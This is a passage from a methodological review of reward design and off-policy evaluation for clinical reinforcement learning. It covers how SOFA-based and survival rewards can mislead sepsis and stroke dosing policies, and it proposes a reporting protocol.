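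The review also casts doubt on the common practice of checking a reward by its correlation with patients' outcomes. In observational studies, SOFA on a fixed day separated those who died from those who survived fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.85. Yet treatment effects on that score explained almost none of the effects on mortality. The change from baseline predicted death less well in the one observational study that measured it (0.76 on day 2 and 0.62 on day 3), but it was the better surrogate in trials. medR selects rewards partly by their correlation with outcomes, and Tan and colleagues report a similar correlation for theirs. Such a correlation shows that sicker patients earn less reward, but not that a treatment that raises the reward saves lives.

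A surrogate may also be less reliable for judging a learned policy than for judging a treatment in an ordinary trial. The trials tested treatments that researchers had some medical reason to try. A learning algorithm compares a vast number of treatment rules and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it is more likely to choose a rule that improves the score without helping the patient.

Deaths can distort a score too. If 20 of 100 patients have a SOFA score of 14 and the other 80 have a score of 6, the average is 7.6. If 15 of the sicker patients then die and drop out of the calculation, the average improves to 6.5. If researchers instead give each dead patient the maximum score of 24, the average worsens to 9.1. Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, describe a trial of vitamin C in which mortality was lower with the vitamin but the change in SOFA was about the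 same. The analysis left out patients who had died, which may have hidden a benefit. Rewards given at each step also stop at death, so the terminal penalty has to make up for all the bad scores that would have followed.

### Treatment inside the score

SOFA has another weakness as a reward for sepsis treatment because its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose. Without a vasopressor, a patient scores 0 if mean arterial pressure is above 70 mmHg and 1 if it is lower. A patient on norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, scores 3 at doses up to 0.1 µg per kilogram per minute and 4 at higher doses, whatever the blood pressure. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, an hour at a dose well below 0.1 is enough to score 3.

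A patient with a pressure of 62 scores 1. A doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.05 and the pressure rises to 75. The treatment has worked, but the score has risen to 3, which brings a penalty of 0.25 under the reward of Raghu and colleagues and 0.6 under that of Zhang and colleagues. If the doctor then stops the drug too early and the pressure drops back to 62, the score returns to 1, which brings a positive reward of the same size. Both reward functions therefore penalize starting an effective treatment and favor stopping it while the patient still needs it.

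This leakage of the action into the reward can even make an estimate look more reliable. Norepinephrine's effect on a patient's organs varies and is hard to learn from records, but its effect on the SOFA score follows a fixed rule that a value model can learn almost without error. If that rule accounts for much of the difference between two policies, the estimated difference will be stable but a poor measure of health.

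How much the leakage matters depends on the rest of the reward. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the rise when the drug starts and the fall when it stops cancel out, apart from discounting, unless the patient is still on the drug when the record ends. Suppose one policy leaves 30% of patients on norepinephrine at that point and another leaves 10%, and the drug adds three points to the score. The average reward then differs by 0.18 per patient, equivalent to a difference of 0.18 percentage points in mortality under their terminal reward of ±50. This is minor in a mixed reward with a large terminal component, but it could decide which policy looks better in a purely physiological one.

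The original score also leaves out some drugs. Doctors often add vasopressin to reduce the norepinephrine dose, and Lambden and colleagues warn that the score is then falsely low. A patient who goes from 0.15 of norepinephrine to 0.08 plus a standard dose of vasopressin drops from 4 points to 3, although the combined dose has risen to 0.18 by their conversion table. The score also omits 546C88, a drug that increased mortality. A patient whose doctors replaced norepinephrine with 546C88 and kept the pressure above 70 would have dropped from 3 or 4 points to 0.

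Other parts of SOFA have similar problems. Dialysis lowers creatinine, which the kidney score uses, and a platelet transfusion raises the platelet count. Sedation interferes with the assessment of consciousness. A patient with moderately poor oxygenation can go from 2 points to 3 when doctors start respiratory support, because the higher scores require it. Lambden and colleagues propose rules for trials to limit these distortions, such as using the last consciousness score recorded before the patient went on a ventilator.

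SOFA-2, an updated version of the score released in 2025, covers more vasopressors and adds dialysis, mechanical circulatory support and non-invasive forms of breathing support (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025, *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*). A low dose of a vasopressor now scores 2 instead of 3, as the point table in ACDIS's *Reviewing SOFA-2* shows. The new version closes the vasopressin gap and reduces the jump at the start of treatment, but it also makes the score depend on more treatments. This dependence is sensible for describing patients, because a patient who needs norepinephrine to keep a normal blood pressure is sicker than one who doesn't. It becomes a problem when the score is also used to reward a program that chooses the dose.

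A reward based on the total SOFA score also counts a point the same in every organ. *Validity of the total SOFA score in patients ≥ 80 years old* found that the same number of points went with very different odds of death depending on the organ, and that more cardiovascular points did not always mean a worse prognosis.

### Collecting reward without recovery

A reward for staying in a safe range can give a higher total to a patient who never recovers than to one who does. For example, a reward function might give 1 for every 4-hour step with a mean arterial pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg. One patient stays in range for all 18 steps on a constant high dose of vasopressors, for a total reward of 18. Another receives less of the drug, spends four steps below the range, recovers and leaves intensive care after ten steps, with a total of 6. A bonus for survival would not change the order, since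 both are alive. Xu and colleagues cite this kind of reward as one to avoid, because it encourages any action that directly raises blood pressure.

Milestone bonuses avoid this because the policy can earn each one only once. Singh and colleagues add a possible penalty if a patient stalls, for example if their high blood pressure shows no meaningful improvement after eight weeks. However, the policy in their framework can influence how often patients are measured, and it may be able to trigger a milestone by measuring more often. Suppose the first bonus requires a fall of 15 mmHg, a patient's true fall is 9, and individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 8. A single reading has a 23% chance of showing the required fall, but ten independent readings have a 92% chance of showing it at least once. Requiring several readings to confirm the improvement would make a milestone much harder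 to trigger this way.

For intensive care, Xu and colleagues propose rewarding changes in health instead of levels, and penalizing treatment. Rewarding changes does stop the repeated rewards, because the patient on constant vasopressors would earn a reward for entering the range and none for staying there. If the pressure falls again when the drug stops, the gain and the loss cancel, and even a small penalty for the drug makes the total reward negative.

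This protection works only if the record includes the withdrawal of the drug, and sepsis records often stop at 72 hours, while the patient is still being treated. A policy can then keep the reward for a normal reading that depends entirely on the drug.

The penalty for treatment is also the same whether the treatment is necessary or only improves the readings. Under medR's sample function for sepsis, letting a patient deteriorate as far as the readings allow would lose less reward than giving two hours of fluid and vasopressor at middle doses. A policy that followed this reward alone could withhold treatment from patients in shock. Xu and colleagues train their sepsis policies with an algorithm that avoids actions doctors rarely took, which limits this danger, but the reward itself provides no such protection. If the penalty were much smaller, heavy treatment to normalize a reading would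 again increase the total reward.

medR's third safeguard shrinks the health score over time to discourage long stays. Because it removes a fraction of the score, it costs a healthy patient more than a sick one. If the score shrinks by 1% per hour, a patient at 0.9 loses 0.009 and a patient at 0.3 loses only 0.003, so the pressure to discharge is weakest for the patients who are doing worst.

The septic shock trial of 546C88 is a more realistic test of the approach. Blood pressure stayed in range on the drug while doctors tried to withdraw the other vasopressors. A reward that rose with better blood pressure and fell with the use of fluids and the usual vasopressors would probably have favoured 546C88 on both counts. A penalty protects patients only if it covers the harmful treatment and is proportionate to the harm, so setting it requires judging beforehand which treatments are harmful.

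### Severity inside the reward

An outcome can also mislead because it reflects how ill patients were before treatment. Rhee studied this using the 44,894 patients in the Korean stroke registry admitted since treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The learned policy chooses treatment once in the acute phase and once at discharge, each time from six options built from antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins. Rhee first compared five families of learning algorithms under a common reward, and none improved on the doctors. Rhee then used one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, to compare the main designs among 14 rewards.

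The standard reward is based on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The reward subtracts the patient's score after three months, divided by 6. It subtracts a further 0.3 for death and adds 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. An intermediate reward is based on the change in stroke severity over the first day, but it is set to 0 for the about 80% of records that lack this measurement. Under this standard reward, FQE estimated the gain of +0.0069 mentioned earlier, which is equivalent to 4% of one point on the mRS.

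Rhee then added a penalty of 0.2 for early neurological deterioration, defined as a worsening of at least four points on a stroke severity scale within 72 hours. This penalty raised the gain to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The dense reward seems to be working as intended, by adding a signal that makes the estimate steadier.

Differences in severity could produce such a gain. Suppose half of the patients have mild strokes, with an average reward of −0.2, and half have severe ones, with an average of −0.6. Two drugs work equally well, but doctors give drug A to 80% of the mild patients and only 20% of the severe ones, and drug B to the rest. The average reward is −0.28 with drug A and −0.52 with drug B. A value model that doesn't include severity predicts −0.28 for a policy of always giving A, an apparent gain of 0.12 over the doctors' average of −0.40. A model that fully accounts for severity predicts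 no gain. The simpler model also predicts no gain if researchers first subtract each patient's expected outcome from the reward.

This subtraction is called *residualization*. Rhee trained a model to predict the mRS score from 743 baseline features, none of them treatments, and changed the terminal reward to

r = −(mRS − predicted mRS) / 6

A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3 receives a reward of 0.17, while a patient with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 1 receives 0. The prediction explains 70% of the variation in outcomes. After the change, the correlation between the reward and initial stroke severity went from −0.52 to −0.05. Rhee also subtracted the predicted probability of deterioration from the deterioration penalty.

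Rhee used a *factorial design* to separate the effects of the two corrections, testing each with and without the other. The table shows the estimated gain over the doctors. The upper right value is calculated from the effects Rhee reports.

| | Raw deterioration penalty | Residualized penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw disability reward | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Residualized disability reward | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

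When neither part of the reward is residualized, the policy seems better than the doctors. When only the disability reward is residualized, it seems worse, and the 95% interval (−0.0111 to −0.0019) excludes zero. When both are residualized, there is no clear difference (p = 0.291). Residualizing only one part of a mixed reward can therefore replace a false benefit with a false harm. Residualizing the disability reward alone lowered the estimate by 0.0167, more than twice the 0.0076 fall from residualizing both (Rhee reports 218.6%). The two corrections interact (p = 0.004), probably because severe strokes are more likely both to worsen early and to end in disability.

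In theory, residualization should not change the gain. The prediction depends only on a patient's condition on arrival, so subtracting it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, as the starting potential does in shaping. A changed estimate suggests that the value model had not separated the effects of severity and treatment, or that it lacked relevant information, since it used 421 features and the prediction model used 743. But the estimate could also have changed because the residualized reward drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good outcome, or because Rhee trained a new policy for each reward.

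A second comparison, of two rewards based on disability after one year, is cleaner because neither includes the death penalty or the bonus. The rewards differ mainly in whether they subtract the average outcome or each patient's predicted outcome. In 35,744 patients, the gain was +0.0133 (p = 0.001) when the reward subtracted the average and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) when it subtracted the prediction.

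Two analyses without reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. Rhee fitted separate outcome models for patients with and without statins, and the apparent benefit of statins fell by 75% after residualization, and by 90% among patients whose characteristics did not largely determine whether they received a statin. A direct analysis of repeat ischaemic strokes found no significant reduction for any of the treatments compared (p = 0.12 to 0.23). These drugs mainly prevent further strokes, so disability after three months may have been a weak measure of their benefit.

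#### Limits of the stroke study

Residualization can remove part of a real benefit. If doctors give a drug mostly to certain kinds of patients, the prediction model attributes some of the drug's effect to those patients' characteristics. When Rhee inserted known effects into synthetic data, 24% to 26% of the effect disappeared, and a theoretical bound put the loss at 27%. When only the disability part of the standard reward was residualized, the gain was +0.0033. Correcting this for a 27% loss gives +0.0045, still less than 3% of one mRS point. The bound assumes that treatment helps all patients equally. If it doesn't, the loss could be larger.

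The study could reliably detect gains of about 0.006 under the residualized reward, so its results are evidence against a large benefit but do not rule out a small one. Its data come from a single registry of 20 specialist hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves little room for improvement. The analysis excluded about 4,900 patients who had no three-month outcome, and their strokes were more severe on average.

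The problem is also barely sequential, since 414 of the 421 features are practically the same at both decisions. Six of the other seven record the treatment, and the last is the severity score, which is missing from most records. The study therefore shows that severity can distort a reward when there is nearly only one decision, but not how large the distortion would be over the 18 steps of a sepsis record. Later measurements in such a record might help a model separate illness from treatment, or they might add new confounding.

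A standard sensitivity check did not reveal the problem. The *E-value* measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. It was 18.37 for the reward with the deterioration penalty, a value that suggests a very robust finding. But Rhee argues that the E-value doesn't address severity that enters through the reward. The figure is also uncertain because Rhee had to convert a difference in policy value into a risk ratio. It ranges from 18 to 302, depending on how many of the 15 cross-validation results count as independent.

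Rhee also compared FQE with the Q-values that the learning algorithms produced. Across about 450 training runs, these direct Q-values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE. The highest ratios call for some caution because a ratio can become very large when the FQE estimate is close to zero. Rhee speculates that gains of 0.10 to 0.32 in other studies might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under FQE. That would require a ratio of about 100, near the top of the range, and Rhee's own table lists those studies as using WIS or matching, not direct Q-values.

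### The faults of mortality as a reward

A reward for survival alone would have shown that the heart drugs were harmful. With some 750 patients in each group, the difference in deaths was about four times its standard error. Most treatments have much smaller effects, for which mortality is a noisy measure. De Grooth and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 110 patients per group to detect a difference of one point in the change in SOFA. One point corresponds to an odds ratio for death of about 1.3, not the 2 they give, because their slope is per standard deviation, which is 2.64 points. At the 28% mortality typical of their trials, that is a fall to 23%, which would take about 1,200 patients per group to detect directly. Mortality requires more patients partly because treatment cannot change many causes of death in intensive care, such as old age and severe chronic illness.

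A survival reward also does not measure the quality of recovery. In the stroke registry, only 1.7% of patients died in hospital, but 29% had an mRS score of 3 or more (at least moderate disability) after three months. A reward for leaving hospital alive would be the same for the 98% of patients who survived their stay. Liventsev and colleagues consider survival a sufficient goal only for the most severe conditions and add that a good outcome depends on the patient's preferences. A survival reward can also encourage what Xu and colleagues call a "Pyrrhic victory", in which the patient survives only through very aggressive treatment, because the reward does not penalize such treatment.

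Counting deaths after discharge includes some that the treatment may not have influenced. Suppose a policy lowers hospital mortality from 20% to 18%, and 5% of the patients who go home die within 90 days for unrelated reasons. The difference in 90-day mortality shrinks to 1.9 percentage points, and the extra deaths add noise, so detecting it takes about 28% more patients. But if some of those deaths result from organ damage or weakness that began in intensive care, leaving them out hides harm.

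A sparse reward can also reflect how ill the patient was at the start. The clearest example in Rhee's study used one-year disability, with a reward given almost entirely at the end, and the apparent gain disappeared after residualization. Death depends on initial illness at least as obviously as disability does, so a terminal reward of ±100 based on survival can produce the same false benefit whenever the value model fails to separate the effect of the patient's condition from that of the treatment.

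Singh and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a program trained on a final outcome will exploit whatever shortcuts the data permit, and that dense rewards tied to the mechanism of disease are the main defence. Results from the stroke registry support their concern about final outcomes but not their remedy. Adding a penalty for early deterioration, a clinically meaningful event close in time to the treatment, made the misleading gain larger and its p-value smaller.

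## Choosing a reward that is clinically valid and can be evaluated

Several methods are meant to combine the clinical validity of a survival reward with the precision a dense reward can offer. They differ mainly in how much the dense reward influences the final policy.

### Admissible rewards

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of reward weights as a search problem. The reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w · φ, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. A policy's value is then

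V = w · μ

where μ is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Prasad and colleagues estimate μ with PDIS. They call a set of weights *admissible* if the policy trained on it passes two tests:

- **Consistency:** the doctors' value divided by the policy's value lies between 1/Δc and Δc.
- **Evaluability:** a lower confidence bound on the policy's value is at least (1 − Δe) times the estimate.

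With the hospital thresholds of Δc = 1.8 and Δe = 0.4, a policy with an estimated value of 10 passes if the doctors' value is between 5.6 and 18 and the lower bound is at least 6. If the designer's weights fail, an algorithm searches for the closest weights that pass. In an HIV simulator, the designer's first proposal rewarded only the number of immune cells, and the search added small penalties for viral load and drugs.

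The hospital task was to decide each hour whether a patient should stay on a ventilator. The reward penalized ventilation beyond 48 hours, having to put a patient back on the ventilator (reintubation), and abnormal vital signs while off it. The table gives the effective sample size (ESS) before and after the search, and the weights the search chose.

| Penalty in the proposed reward | ESS before | ESS after | New weight on long ventilation | New weight on reintubation | New weight on abnormal vital signs |
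|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 8 | 14 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Reintubation only | 304 | 352 | −0.07 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 32 | 37 | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.66 |
| All three equally | 16 | 33 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The ESS rose in all four cases but stayed below 40 in three of them. With an ESS of 14, the estimated rate of an event that affects 20% of patients has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

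The method favours rewards that are easy to evaluate. Before the search, the reward that penalizes only reintubation produced the policy with the highest ESS, which made it the easiest to evaluate. A policy can avoid that penalty completely by never taking anyone off the ventilator, which no doctor would accept as a goal but which presumably agrees with most of the recorded hours. Prasad and colleagues also found that the admissible weights clustered where the reward favours long ventilation, which they recognize as the bias they expected in past practice.

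The search can also give a weight the opposite sign from the one the designer intended. In the third row, the weight of −0.21 turns the reintubation penalty into a bonus, which rewards taking patients off the ventilator too early. Designers could prevent this by fixing the sign of each weight. Neither test could detect a reward that encourages fatal treatment, because all 6,883 admissions ended in successful discharge.

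Both tests also use ratios, so their results depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If the doctors' value is 1 and the policy's is 4, the policy fails the consistency test at Δc = 1.8. Adding 10 to both values gives a ratio of 11 to 14, and the same policy passes. Admissibility is therefore more useful as a filter after clinicians have chosen the features and signs than as a way to choose between clinical goals.

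### Using proxies only to discard treatments

Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, give dense rewards a smaller role. They reason that SOFA and lactate may be too imprecise to identify the best dose but good enough to identify doses to avoid. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network that gives each treatment separate values for survival and for four proxies, which are the changes in SOFA and in lactate over one step and over two.
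2. In each state, draw many random sets of weights for these values. For each set, pick a treatment at random, with better odds for treatments that have a high weighted value.
3. Keep every treatment picked at least once and discard the others.
4. Train a second policy on 90-day survival alone (±100), choosing only among the remaining treatments.

The designer doesn't have to fix the weights, because the two-stage method removes a treatment only if it does badly under nearly all of them. In a sepsis simulator, this method gave stable results as the proxies' weight rose from 0.1 to 1. When the researchers instead added the proxies directly to the reward of an ordinary learning algorithm, the policy's true return fell from 2 to −8 over the same range, which was worse than with the survival reward alone.

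They then applied the method to 20,912 intensive care stays. The table gives the mean and standard error over ten runs.

| Pruning | Treatments left, of 25 | Doctor's own choice still available | WIS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 19.7 | 95% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83% | 41 ± 15 |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49% | 66 ± 19 |

The doctors' value was 51.9, and the best policy from conservative Q-learning without pruning reached 35 ± 21. Without discounting, a value of 66 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, compared with 24% for the doctors. But the standard error of 19 corresponds to 9.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 7-point reduction in mortality.

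Pruning doesn't solve the evaluation problem, because the final reward is still sparse. The strictly pruned policy chose the same treatment as the doctors in only 22% of cases. To avoid weights of zero, Shirali and colleagues gave the policy a 1% chance of departing from its recommendation, divided among the other 24 treatments. Each disagreement therefore makes the policy's probability of the recorded treatment about 2,400 times smaller than if they had agreed, so the ESS is likely to be very low. Shirali and colleagues also point out that WIS is biased towards policies close to the doctors' own. Stricter pruning increased agreement with the doctors, so it may have raised the estimates partly through this bias.

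The second stage cannot recover a treatment that the first discards. In a separate simulation of landing a spacecraft, the method tolerated considerable random noise in the proxies. Such noise tends to average out, but an error shared by several proxies does not. SOFA adds points when a doctor starts norepinephrine, so two of the four sepsis proxies penalize a treatment that may be working. Pruning mostly removed extreme doses and combinations such as little fluid with a high vasopressor dose. A doctor might still choose that combination for a patient whose heart cannot cope with more fluid.

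### Training on a dense reward and evaluating on survival

A simpler approach is to train on any reward that helps learning and then estimate how many patients would survive under the resulting policy. If a dense reward favours a harmful drug, estimated survival should fall. Tan and colleagues judged their policies on patient outcomes in this way, whereas Xu and colleagues scored theirs with another generated reward.

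A dense reward can also help researchers choose between candidate policies. Suppose they compare 100 equally good policies, and each survival estimate has an independent error of 3 percentage points. The best-looking policy will appear about 7.5 points better than it is. Re-estimating its survival on new patients removes this inflation, but the policy was still chosen by chance. If the policies differ in quality, a dense reward that tracks survival can make the choice less random, and researchers can keep the survival estimate for the final test.

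Rewarding only survival makes the off-policy estimate more variable. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) evaluated policies on mixtures of two rewards, one for survival and one for a short hospital stay. For a policy that imitates the doctors and stays the same whatever the mixture, the WIS confidence interval was 0.005 wide when only length of stay counted and 0.824 wide when only mortality counted. These widths aren't directly comparable because the two rewards are in different units. But the mortality interval is nearly as wide as the whole range of WIS estimates in the study, from 0.045 to 0.913, so it gives almost no information about the policy's effect on mortality. If survival is partly predictable before the end of the record, potential-based shaping or a doubly robust estimator can recover some precision without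 changing the outcome being evaluated.

### Keeping objectives separate

Adding rewards together requires deciding how much weight to give each outcome. Multi-objective methods postpone this decision. Bansal and Sharma trained three models that take the trade-off as an input, so a clinician could give survival 70% of the weight and length of stay 30% without retraining them. They compared these models with the imitation policy (BC) and two conventional policies, CQL and DDQN, trained on equal weights. The table gives the estimates when all the weight is on mortality.

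| Policy | WIS | Width of WIS interval | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA DT (multi-objective) | 0.913 | 0.621 | 0.529 |
| CQL | 0.883 | 0.005 | 0.502 |
| Adaptive CPQL (multi-objective) | 0.760 | 0.889 | 0.325 |
| Conditioned CPQL (multi-objective) | 0.707 | 0.918 | 0.352 |
| DDQN | 0.664 | 0.002 | 0.574 |
| BC | 0.045 | 0.824 | 0.529 |

Bansal and Sharma consider the transformer-based PEDA DT the most promising. Its estimated value is 0.868 higher than the imitation policy's under WIS, but the two are exactly equal under FQE. DDQN ranks first under FQE and fifth under WIS. The FQE intervals are at most 0.003 wide, but this evidently reflects the method's consistency rather than its accuracy.

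The WIS estimates for CQL and DDQN are also suspicious because they are the same at every mixture of the two objectives. A fixed policy's value is the weighted average of its values on each objective, so a constant estimate would require those two values to be equal, but FQE gives CQL 0.502 on mortality and 0.590 on length of stay. Bansal and Sharma attribute the constant estimates to the fixed trade-off used in training, but the imitation policy is also fixed, and its estimate falls from 0.904 to 0.045 as the weight moves to mortality. The WIS calculation may not have applied the mixtures to CQL and DDQN.

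Even when objectives are separated, each one can still be flawed. Zhao warns that a reward for short stays can encourage premature discharge. A patient who dies on the first day would also score well on this objective, because the stay was short.

Researchers can report objectives separately without a multi-objective algorithm. WIS is linear in the reward, so they can estimate survival, organ function and drug use for any policy, then combine the results using whatever weights a reader prefers.

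### Evaluating each policy under several rewards

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used what they call *cross off-policy evaluation* to test whether policies still score well when the reward's weights change. The policies set the oxygen concentration and the end-expiratory pressure, which keeps the lungs open between breaths, for ventilated Covid-19 patients. The reward combined interim terms for gas exchange with a final term for mortality, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. They trained policies under six relative weights, from 0.25 to 8, and evaluated each promising policy under the five weights not used in its training.

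Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good in the first evaluation, but 44% of those failed the second. The researchers could not have distinguished the policies that failed from the rest with a single set of weights.

The six weights provide less information than they seem to. If the estimator is linear in the reward, a policy's estimated gain over the doctors is a + kb, where a and b are its gains on the two components and k is the relative weight. A gain that is positive at k = 0.25 and at k = 8 must be positive everywhere in between. Passing the test is therefore close to improving both components, which researchers could check directly. (This holds only roughly for the estimator in the study, MAGIC, which blends importance weighting with a model's predictions.)

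Roggeveen and colleagues stress that each component of the reward must be clinically desirable on its own. A dose penalty would not qualify as a separate component, because the best policy under it would be to give no treatment.

Cross-evaluation also cannot detect errors that all the rewards share. The importance weights are the same under all six rewards, so a policy that looks good because of a few patients who happened to do well can score well under every one. The study kept 30% of its 1,118 admissions, about 335, for testing, and an average stay of 12.8 days contains about 300 hourly decisions. One model with excellent results in both rounds was biased against one combination of pressure and oxygen, which the researchers found only by inspecting its values for each treatment.

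### Checking a reward before use

Researchers can also test a reward before training a policy on it, usually by checking whether patients with higher total rewards survive more often. However, a useless reward can pass this test. Suppose each patient's reward is the negative of their admission SOFA score. Sicker patients have lower rewards and die more often, so the reward correlates well with survival. But no treatment can change the reward, so every policy has the same value.

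medR's selection procedure also checks whether a reward favours improvement on low doses. Xu and colleagues found that one sepsis reward, which a language model wrote in a single attempt, had a correlation of 0.73 with patient outcomes, higher than medR's 0.68. On the low-dose criterion it reached only 0.50, compared with 0.69 for medR. The policy trained on it also did much worse than medR's under the separate scoring reward (−28.7 against −12.4). This supports using more than one criterion, although medR has an advantage on the low-dose test because its reward already penalizes doses.

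Similar checks on policies have the same weakness. Some studies plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality is often lowest where the two agree, which seems to support the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found this U-shaped curve for their learned policy, but also for random doses and for no treatment. With no treatment, the difference is the dose received, and sicker patients receive higher doses. The curves for the learned policy and random doses looked similar to the no-treatment curve because most of the available doses were tiny compared with the largest ones in the records.

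Shirali and colleagues measured how well a policy's Q-values separate survivors from patients who died. For one version of conservative Q-learning, mortality was 24.6 percentage points higher in the lowest quarter of Q-values than in the highest, but the policy's WIS estimate was only 14. Another algorithm, which stays closer to the doctors' choices, had a smaller mortality gap of 14.8 points but a higher WIS estimate of 51. A policy's Q-values can identify patients who are likely to die even if the policy doesn't choose good treatments for them. The WIS estimates are weak evidence too, because their standard errors are around 20.

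Completed randomized trials would provide a stronger test. Researchers could calculate the reward for both groups in a trial and check whether it is higher for the treatment that saved more lives. A sepsis reward that was higher for 546C88 than for placebo would fail. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a difference in reward reflects the treatment. Residualization can only approximate this in ordinary records. However, many trials are too small or lack the repeated measurements that a dense reward needs.

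Reward design rarely gets a paper of its own. Basu and colleagues argue that reward engineering is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical time series, and that researchers should benchmark and publish reward designs and receive credit for them as research contributions. The sepsis literature supports their case, as Luo and colleagues note that studies have weighted the same reward components differently and call for a systematic re-evaluation. A benchmark would still need a standard for judging rewards. Scoring them by agreement with randomized trials would be better than scoring them by the estimated values of the resulting policies, which would give designers an incentive to choose rewards that are easy to satisfy.

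### A reporting protocol for the sepsis task

The following protocol applies these methods to fluid and vasopressor dosing. No single item is enough, because each leaves some failures undetected.

| Item | Failure it can detect or prevent | Failure it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and weights fixed in advance | Choosing the reward that gives the best result | A bad reward chosen in advance |
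| ESS | An estimate based on a handful of patients | Confounding, or high-weight patients missing from the sample |
| Naive baselines | An evaluation that favours absurd policies | Errors specific to the learned policy |
| Results by component | A gain in one outcome that hides a loss in another | A component that measures the wrong thing |
| Sensitivity to weights | A conclusion that depends on arbitrary weights | An important outcome missing from the reward |
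| Survival estimate beside the dense one | A large increase in deaths | A small increase in deaths, or confounding |
| Second estimator | Errors specific to one method | Errors that both methods share |
| Clinician review | Implausible or dangerous recommendations | Small differences in average outcome |

Suppose the researchers choose 90-day survival as the main outcome, scoring survival as 100 and death as 0, without discounting. The dense reward adds k points for each one-point fall in the SOFA score, leaving out the cardiovascular part because it depends on the vasopressor dose. They set k = 1, so a one-point fall counts as much as a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of survival. Before opening the test data, they write down k, the range of k for the sensitivity analysis and the rules for missing measurements. Zhao recommends also testing on later years or other hospitals,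 because changes in practice don't show up in a random split. Zhao also advises against coding absolute clinical prohibitions only as large penalties, because gains elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. The researchers should instead remove forbidden doses from the list of actions.

**Effective sample size (ESS).** Even with equal weights, a mortality estimate from the 25 matching patients in the study by Gottesman and colleagues would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. An ESS of 200 reduces this to 2.9 points. Detecting a fall in mortality from 21% to 18% with 80% power would take an ESS of about 1,300, even if mortality under the doctors' treatment were known exactly. The researchers should set a minimum ESS in advance and report that any policy with a lower ESS cannot be evaluated with these records.

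**Naive baselines** should include random doses, no treatment, and a policy that imitates the doctors. The imitation policy is especially useful because its value should be close to the doctors' observed average. If an estimator misses that average by a wide margin, or gives random doses a higher value than the doctors' treatment as in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, its estimate for the learned policy should not be trusted.

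**Components and weights.** Suppose the evaluation gives these results:

| | Doctors | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival (%) | 79.0 | 78.0 | −1.0 |
| Average fall in SOFA | 1.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |
| Total with k = 1 | 80.5 | 81.0 | +0.5 |
| Total with k = 0.5 | 79.75 | 79.5 | −0.25 |

The learned policy has the higher total with k = 1, although fewer of its patients survive. The ranking changes at k = 0.67, so the conclusion depends on how much a SOFA point is worth. These totals describe one fixed policy, so the researchers should also retrain the policy with different values of k and report how often the recommended doses change. Zhao considers this sensitivity a primary result. If small changes in the reward produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with its objective and has not identified a best policy.

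Averages can also hide harm to small groups. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), a study of programs that request findings before they commit to an action, argues that clinical policies should not be chosen on total reward alone. One of the study's high-risk subgroups contained only two cases. In the sepsis example, an overall ESS of 200 might leave about 20 for the sickest tenth of patients, and probably fewer, because overlap is usually worst there.

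Reporting survival separately from the dense-reward estimate lets readers see a possible harm that a single interval for the total reward would hide. With an ESS of 200, the 95% interval for the difference in survival runs from about −7 to +5 percentage points. If the fall in SOFA has a standard deviation of 3 points, its standard error is only 0.2. The improvement in SOFA is then clear, but the policy could still be causing seven extra deaths per hundred patients.

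Weighted importance sampling (WIS) and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) fail in different ways, so a disagreement between them, like the one in Bansal and Sharma's benchmark, is a sign that at least one estimate may be wrong. Zhao treats agreement only as a diagnostic, because both methods rely on the same recorded variables and an unmeasured confounder would affect both.

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to choose cases for clinicians to review when researchers have a learned model of how patients respond to treatment. It selects patients for whom the policy recommends unexpectedly aggressive treatment or the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome. Clinicians then compare the simulated course with what happened in hospital. For the sepsis task, the review should also include some randomly chosen patients, since errors can occur where nothing looks surprising.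 Reviewers should judge each dose before learning whether the patient survived, so the outcome doesn't influence them. They may still reject an unfamiliar treatment that would have helped, or approve a familiar one that does harm.
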